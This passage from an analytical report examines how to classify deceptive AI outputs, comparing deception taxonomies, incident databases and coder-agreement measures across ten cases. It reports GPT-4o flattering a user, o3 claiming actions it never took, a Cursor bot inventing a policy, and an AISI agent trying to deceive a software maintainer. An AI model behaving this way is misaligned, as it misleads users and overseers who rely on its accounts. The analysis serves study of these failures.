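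The mechanism is easier to classify, since the attribution to Le Point was a fabrication. The purpose is coded as "behavioural" only because there is no evidence of a strategy. The answer was wrong about both the soldiers and the source, but the table lists "sources" because the magazine's name made the claim credible. If the table coded the video instead, the row would read ruse, mimicry, fabrication and "outside the scheme".

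In the rubbish case, the writer thought the park was at fault for having no bins. This isn't obviously a false belief, because it is partly a moral opinion, but it includes a factual mistake about what such parks expect of visitors. None of the nine military kinds of deception applies. GPT-4o left out the case against the writer, which resembles masking, but nobody set out to hide it.

The earlier rule for separating omission from misleading implication is also hard to apply here. The belief came from the writer, which suggests omission, but besides leaving it uncorrected, GPT-4o praised the writer and blamed the park. "Misleading implication" fits better, although the reply strengthened the belief rather than creating it. The object is also hard to code. Shi and colleagues group sycophancy benchmarks with those on a model's reports of its own beliefs and confidence, but the writer was wrong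 about the park, not about GPT-4o's opinion, so a second coder could defend "world" just as well.

### Falsehoods nobody intended

The Cursor bot's rule and o3's story about a laptop don't fit categories that require intent. The best defence of those categories is that they were never meant to cover mistakes. The word "lie" is useful because it describes the speaker's intent, and it would lose that use if it covered every false sentence.

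This is a good reason to define "lie" narrowly. But a narrow definition doesn't help someone sort a thousand misleading answers, because they would have to settle the question of intent first.

Databases of AI incidents avoid this difficulty by recording intent in a separate field. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies the cause of a risk by entity (human or AI), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. Under these definitions, the Arup fraud is human and intentional, and the Cursor rule is AI and unintentional. The flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update would presumably be unintentional too.

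### Assistants that repeat a planted story

Military writers could reply that their classifications already cover Meta AI as an information channel. It needs no special category, just as none is needed for the Spanish officials in Operation Mincemeat, who passed false British documents to the Germans.

But those officials let the Germans see the papers themselves. If they had passed on only a summary that began "According to the British high command", the Germans would have had much less to examine, and a historian would want to describe the summary as well as the papers. AI assistants normally produce summaries of this kind.

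The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, uses a counterfactual test for such cases. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. When Meta AI gives a reader a story from a pro-Russian website, the case passes the test if the reader would never have visited the site, but not if they would have found the same story through a search engine. The test is sensible for deciding what belongs in a database, but it makes the code depend on what each reader would otherwise have done.

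### Beliefs the user already had

The idea that the park was at fault came from the writer, not GPT-4o. This fits Chisholm and Feehan's scheme, which has a category for causing someone to keep a false belief. Military deception can also build on existing beliefs. Rowe and Rothstein list six principles of good deception from an earlier work by Fowler and Nesbitt, including reinforcing what the enemy already expects. When Stalin was deceived in 1941, part of the false belief came from him.

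The defence succeeds for the belief, but the source of the evidence is still unusual. A human deceiver normally knows something the target doesn't, while an assistant giving advice about a quarrel has only the user's account. If that account is one-sided, the assistant bases its judgement on a misleading source, and the user then takes that judgement as an outside opinion. None of the four schemes in the table records that the user is both the source of the mistake and its victim.

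### True statements that mislead

Of the cases that fit poorly, Mistral's answer about Volnoye fits existing categories best, because it is a standard case of misleading implication. The main difficulty is finding evidence that it misleads, since a reader who distrusts the Russian ministry may take "according to the ministry" as a warning, while another may take it as confirmation.

The FTC's test of how reasonable consumers would understand a claim could be used to decide whether the answer is misleading. A researcher could set in advance the share of wrong responses that counts as misleading, then show the answer to a panel and ask who controls Volnoye. This takes more work than a fact-check, but it doesn't require changing the category.

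### Misplaced doubt and misplaced trust

A reader in Latvia who unknowingly gets a correct election date from Sputnik may assume that it came from the election commission. That reader has a false belief about the source, so the usual definition fits. But many readers probably assume nothing about the source and just trust the answer more than they would trust Sputnik, so the table marks "omission" as stretched.

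A viewer who becomes unsure whether a genuine recording is real has no firm false belief, so this doubt is hard to classify as deception if deception requires one. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure can capture the change because it treats belief as a matter of degree. If a politician calls the recording fake and the viewer's estimated probability that it is real falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the distance from the truth rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

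The drawback is that this also counts harmless caution. A teacher who tells pupils to check whether videos are real will make them slightly less sure of some real ones. To exclude such cases, a coder would have to set a minimum change in confidence or count only doubt that the evidence doesn't justify.

Incident records have started to include categories for this kind of damage. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of harm in 13 categories, one of which is "epistemic harm", and Atherton and McGregor let editors name "epistemic integrity" as the interest that was harmed. But the tracker rates single incidents, so it doesn't capture harms that build up over many events, such as a gradual loss of trust in genuine recordings.

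### Responsibility spread over several parties

At least four parties contributed to the Le Point answer: whoever made the video, the websites that spread it, the service that found the story for the assistant, and Meta. The best defence of the older schemes is that they describe acts and leave courts to divide the blame afterwards. The tribunal in the Air Canada case did this without knowing what kind of chatbot the airline used.

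That is enough for a lawsuit against one company, but a classification meant to point to a remedy must also show who could have prevented the error. The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the developer, who built the system, and the deployer, who operated or intentionally used it. Atherton and McGregor add that responsibility may also lie with operators, institutions and users, and that naming a system does not mean it was solely responsible.

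Neither field suits the person who planted the story. "Deployer" covers attackers who use an AI system themselves, such as the Arup thieves. It does not cover the owner of a website that Meta AI reads, because the owner has not operated Meta AI, even though the false answer may depend entirely on that website.

### What counts as an incident

Most of the ten cases would probably never enter an incident database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one such database, the AI Incidents Monitor, which searches news media for cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the OECD's definition of an incident. The definition requires injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, so a false belief counts only if it leads to one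 of these. The Arup fraud qualifies because the company lost money, and the "Big sis Billie" case qualifies because a man died.

The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, in which something outside the system prevented the harm. AISI's agent could qualify because the maintainer refused its code. The Cursor case might qualify because users announced that they were cancelling. But Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay inside testing and wrong answers that nobody relied on. This rules out the answers about Le Point, Volnoye and the Latvian election, as well as o3's claim and GPT-4o's praise, which all come from tests or studies. Microsoft's case is also excluded because the company counted attempts to influence assistants through the summary buttons, not any resulting harm, which leaves four of the ten cases.

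This is reasonable for a record of harm, but it means that these databases mostly contain deception that somebody noticed and reported. MIT finds that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. A deepfake fraud leaves a bank record, while someone who believes a biased summary may never find out that it was biased. The share of deepfakes in reported incidents is therefore poor evidence of their share of all misleading output.

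Laws can be narrower still. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, lists deception by a model as a reportable incident only when the model deceives its own developer in a way that undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. That definition would not cover the AISI agent's attempt to deceive a software maintainer, who is not the developer. Shi and colleagues' list of audiences also omits outsiders.

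### How many cases end up as "other"

Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and could code 1,480 of them by cause. They attributed 42% to AI and 38% to humans, and put 21% under "other". They classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, so about 30% were neither. For timing, they put 25% under "other".

These are risks that documents describe, not events that happened, and the coders followed each document's wording without guessing at intent. "Other" covers both risks that arise from humans and AI together and risks for which the document doesn't identify a cause. It would therefore include both the Le Point answer, which has two known causes, and an anonymous rumour, whose cause is unknown.

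Far fewer real incidents are coded "other". In the AI Incident Database, only 8 incidents have that code on the entity field, compared with 958 coded as occurring after deployment. This is weak evidence that the categories fit well, because news reports of actual events may identify a culprit more often than general warnings do, and coders may feel pressure to choose between "human" and "AI" when a report describes both.

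In *RiskNet*, a dataset of 54,386 incidents built from news reports, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that a broad "other" label may reveal a new kind of risk and not just a coding error. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a scheme based on the technology of its time can go out of date. Under a scheme designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, most incidents would now be classed as "other".

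Some classification schemes let coders record uncertainty. For example, a scheme that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed for the AI Incident Database has a "Maybe" option for an unclear link between a system and a harm.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that another scheme in the same database marks each label as "known" or "potential". The scheme classifies technical failures, so it is of little use for deepfakes, which harm people even when the software works as designed.

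### Agreement between coders

Few of these projects have published figures on agreement between coders, and none of the figures concerns kinds of deception. Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, and they say they have not formally tested whether outsiders can apply the categories. CSET had two people classify each incident independently. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving a number, that better definitions and examples reduced but didn't remove the differences between coders, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experiences.

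Zhang and colleagues report that two experts labeling 2,285 incidents reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, which is substantial agreement. But the experts were reviewing labels suggested by a language model, and two people who start from the same suggestion will tend to agree. The model that Zhang and colleagues then used to label the whole dataset matched the experts' labels for intent in 78% of test cases. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was only 0.54, probably because it did badly on the rarer labels.

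*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures of measurement in AI systems into six classes. Its author and a second coder agreed on how to classify all 20 incidents, giving a kappa of 1.00. With so few incidents, the true agreement rate could still be about 83%, or a kappa of about 0.79. The paper discloses that the second coder wrote a work it cites. Both coders classified one borderline incident by the cause named in the report and another by the part of the system that had mainly failed, so a third person might have classified them differently.

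*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a scheme for AI security incidents, allows several labels for each case and therefore uses the Jaccard index:

J = number of labels both coders chose / number of labels either coder chose

The Jaccard index (J) is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of distinct labels they used. If one coder labels the Arup call "ruse" and "display" and another chooses only "ruse", J is 1/2. Three coders averaged 0.71 on five incidents and disagreed most about the type of harm. ChatGPT's agreement with them was around 0.55. Unlike kappa, the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the 0.71 is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' kappa of 0.74.

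Two studies described earlier provide the closest available figures on how consistently people classify deception itself. Yeo and colleagues' experts agreed fairly well after discussing how to merge their labels, but Liang and colleagues' raters barely agreed on what counted as paltering or empty rhetoric. For the ten cases in the table, coders would probably agree most on fabrication and least on purpose, but nobody has tested this.

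### Lessons from deceptive design

Researchers who study manipulative websites have also produced several rival classifications. When he serves as an expert witness, the designer Harry Brignull uses the one by Mathur et al., as he explains in deceptive.design's *Introducing the Mathur et al. taxonomy*. Mathur and six colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago analysed about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 deceptive patterns. They sorted these into 15 types, such as countdown timers, hidden costs and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

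Brignull also explains deceptive patterns by the strategy they use, such as exploiting people's expectations or making a choice hard to understand. He didn't turn these strategies into a taxonomy, because one pattern often combines several, and "trick wording" can work differently on two websites. A list of visible features suits a court, which needs to know what a page did, but explaining why the page worked requires the strategies. DarkBench's six patterns are used to test chatbots, and Babel and colleagues' four levels help decide when human-like design is acceptable.

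Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that conflicting definitions of incidents cause trouble because legal duties depend on them, but that several taxonomies can be useful together if they answer different questions. There is therefore no need to pick the best of the four schemes in the table.

Because the shopping-site list relies on visible features, it can also include cases where nobody is deceived. A customer who can't find the cancel button may not believe anything false, and a countdown timer may be accurate. Coders can agree perfectly that a page contains a timer without knowing whether it deceived anyone.

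### Four possible repairs

Dropping the intent requirement would be the simplest change. The Cursor rule and o3's claim would then count as false statements and "Big sis Billie" as a display, so the military list would cover six of the ten cases instead of three. Coders could also classify cases from what they can observe. However, an honest mistake and a planned fraud would get the same label, even though the mistake calls for better software and the fraud for a police response. Recording intent in a separate field, with "unknown" as an option, would avoid most of this problem.

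**Allowing several labels** per case suits mixed cases, such as the Arup call. It also avoids arguments over whether a sentence about a single favourable trial is an omission or a misleading implication. But the label totals no longer add up to the number of cases, and coders who are unsure can add labels to be safe. Extra labels don't help when none fits, as with GPT-4o's praise and the military list.

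**Recording who originated a falsehood separately from who voiced it** handles cases where assistants repeat planted stories and cases where users supply the mistake themselves. It also helps identify the right remedy, since a planted page and an assistant's wording need different fixes. But the origin can be hard to find. GDI's test with blocked websites suggested that a claim may not come even from the page an assistant cites for it, so many origins would have to be recorded as "unknown".

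**Classifying by the effect on the recipient** handles doubt and misplaced trust better than any other repair, and it doesn't require a theory of the machine's mind. But the evidence it requires is usually missing. Only three of the ten cases give good reason to think that a particular person believed the falsehood: the Arup worker sent the money, Cursor's customers announced cancellations, and the man in New Jersey set out for New York. The same answer can also mislead one reader and not another, and a developer can't work out what to change from the effect alone.

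These repairs are compatible, because each can be a separate field in the same record. Four of the cases would then look like this:

| Case | Originated by | Voiced by | Mechanism | Evidence of purpose | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup video call | Criminals | Imitated colleagues | Fabrication | Strong | 15 transfers |
| Meta AI crediting Le Point | Unknown maker of the video | Meta AI | Fabrication | For the video, not for Meta AI | None, since it was a test |
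| Cursor bot's device rule | The bot | The bot | Fabrication | None | Users announced cancellations |
| GPT-4o's praise | The person who asked | GPT-4o | Misleading implication (stretched) | None from a single reply | Unknown |

A reviewer with only a transcript can identify who stated the falsehood and usually the mechanism. Determining the origin, purpose and effect requires an investigation, an experiment or an interview. A company that reviews thousands of conversations might therefore record the first two for every conversation and investigate the other three only for a random sample and for cases where someone was harmed.
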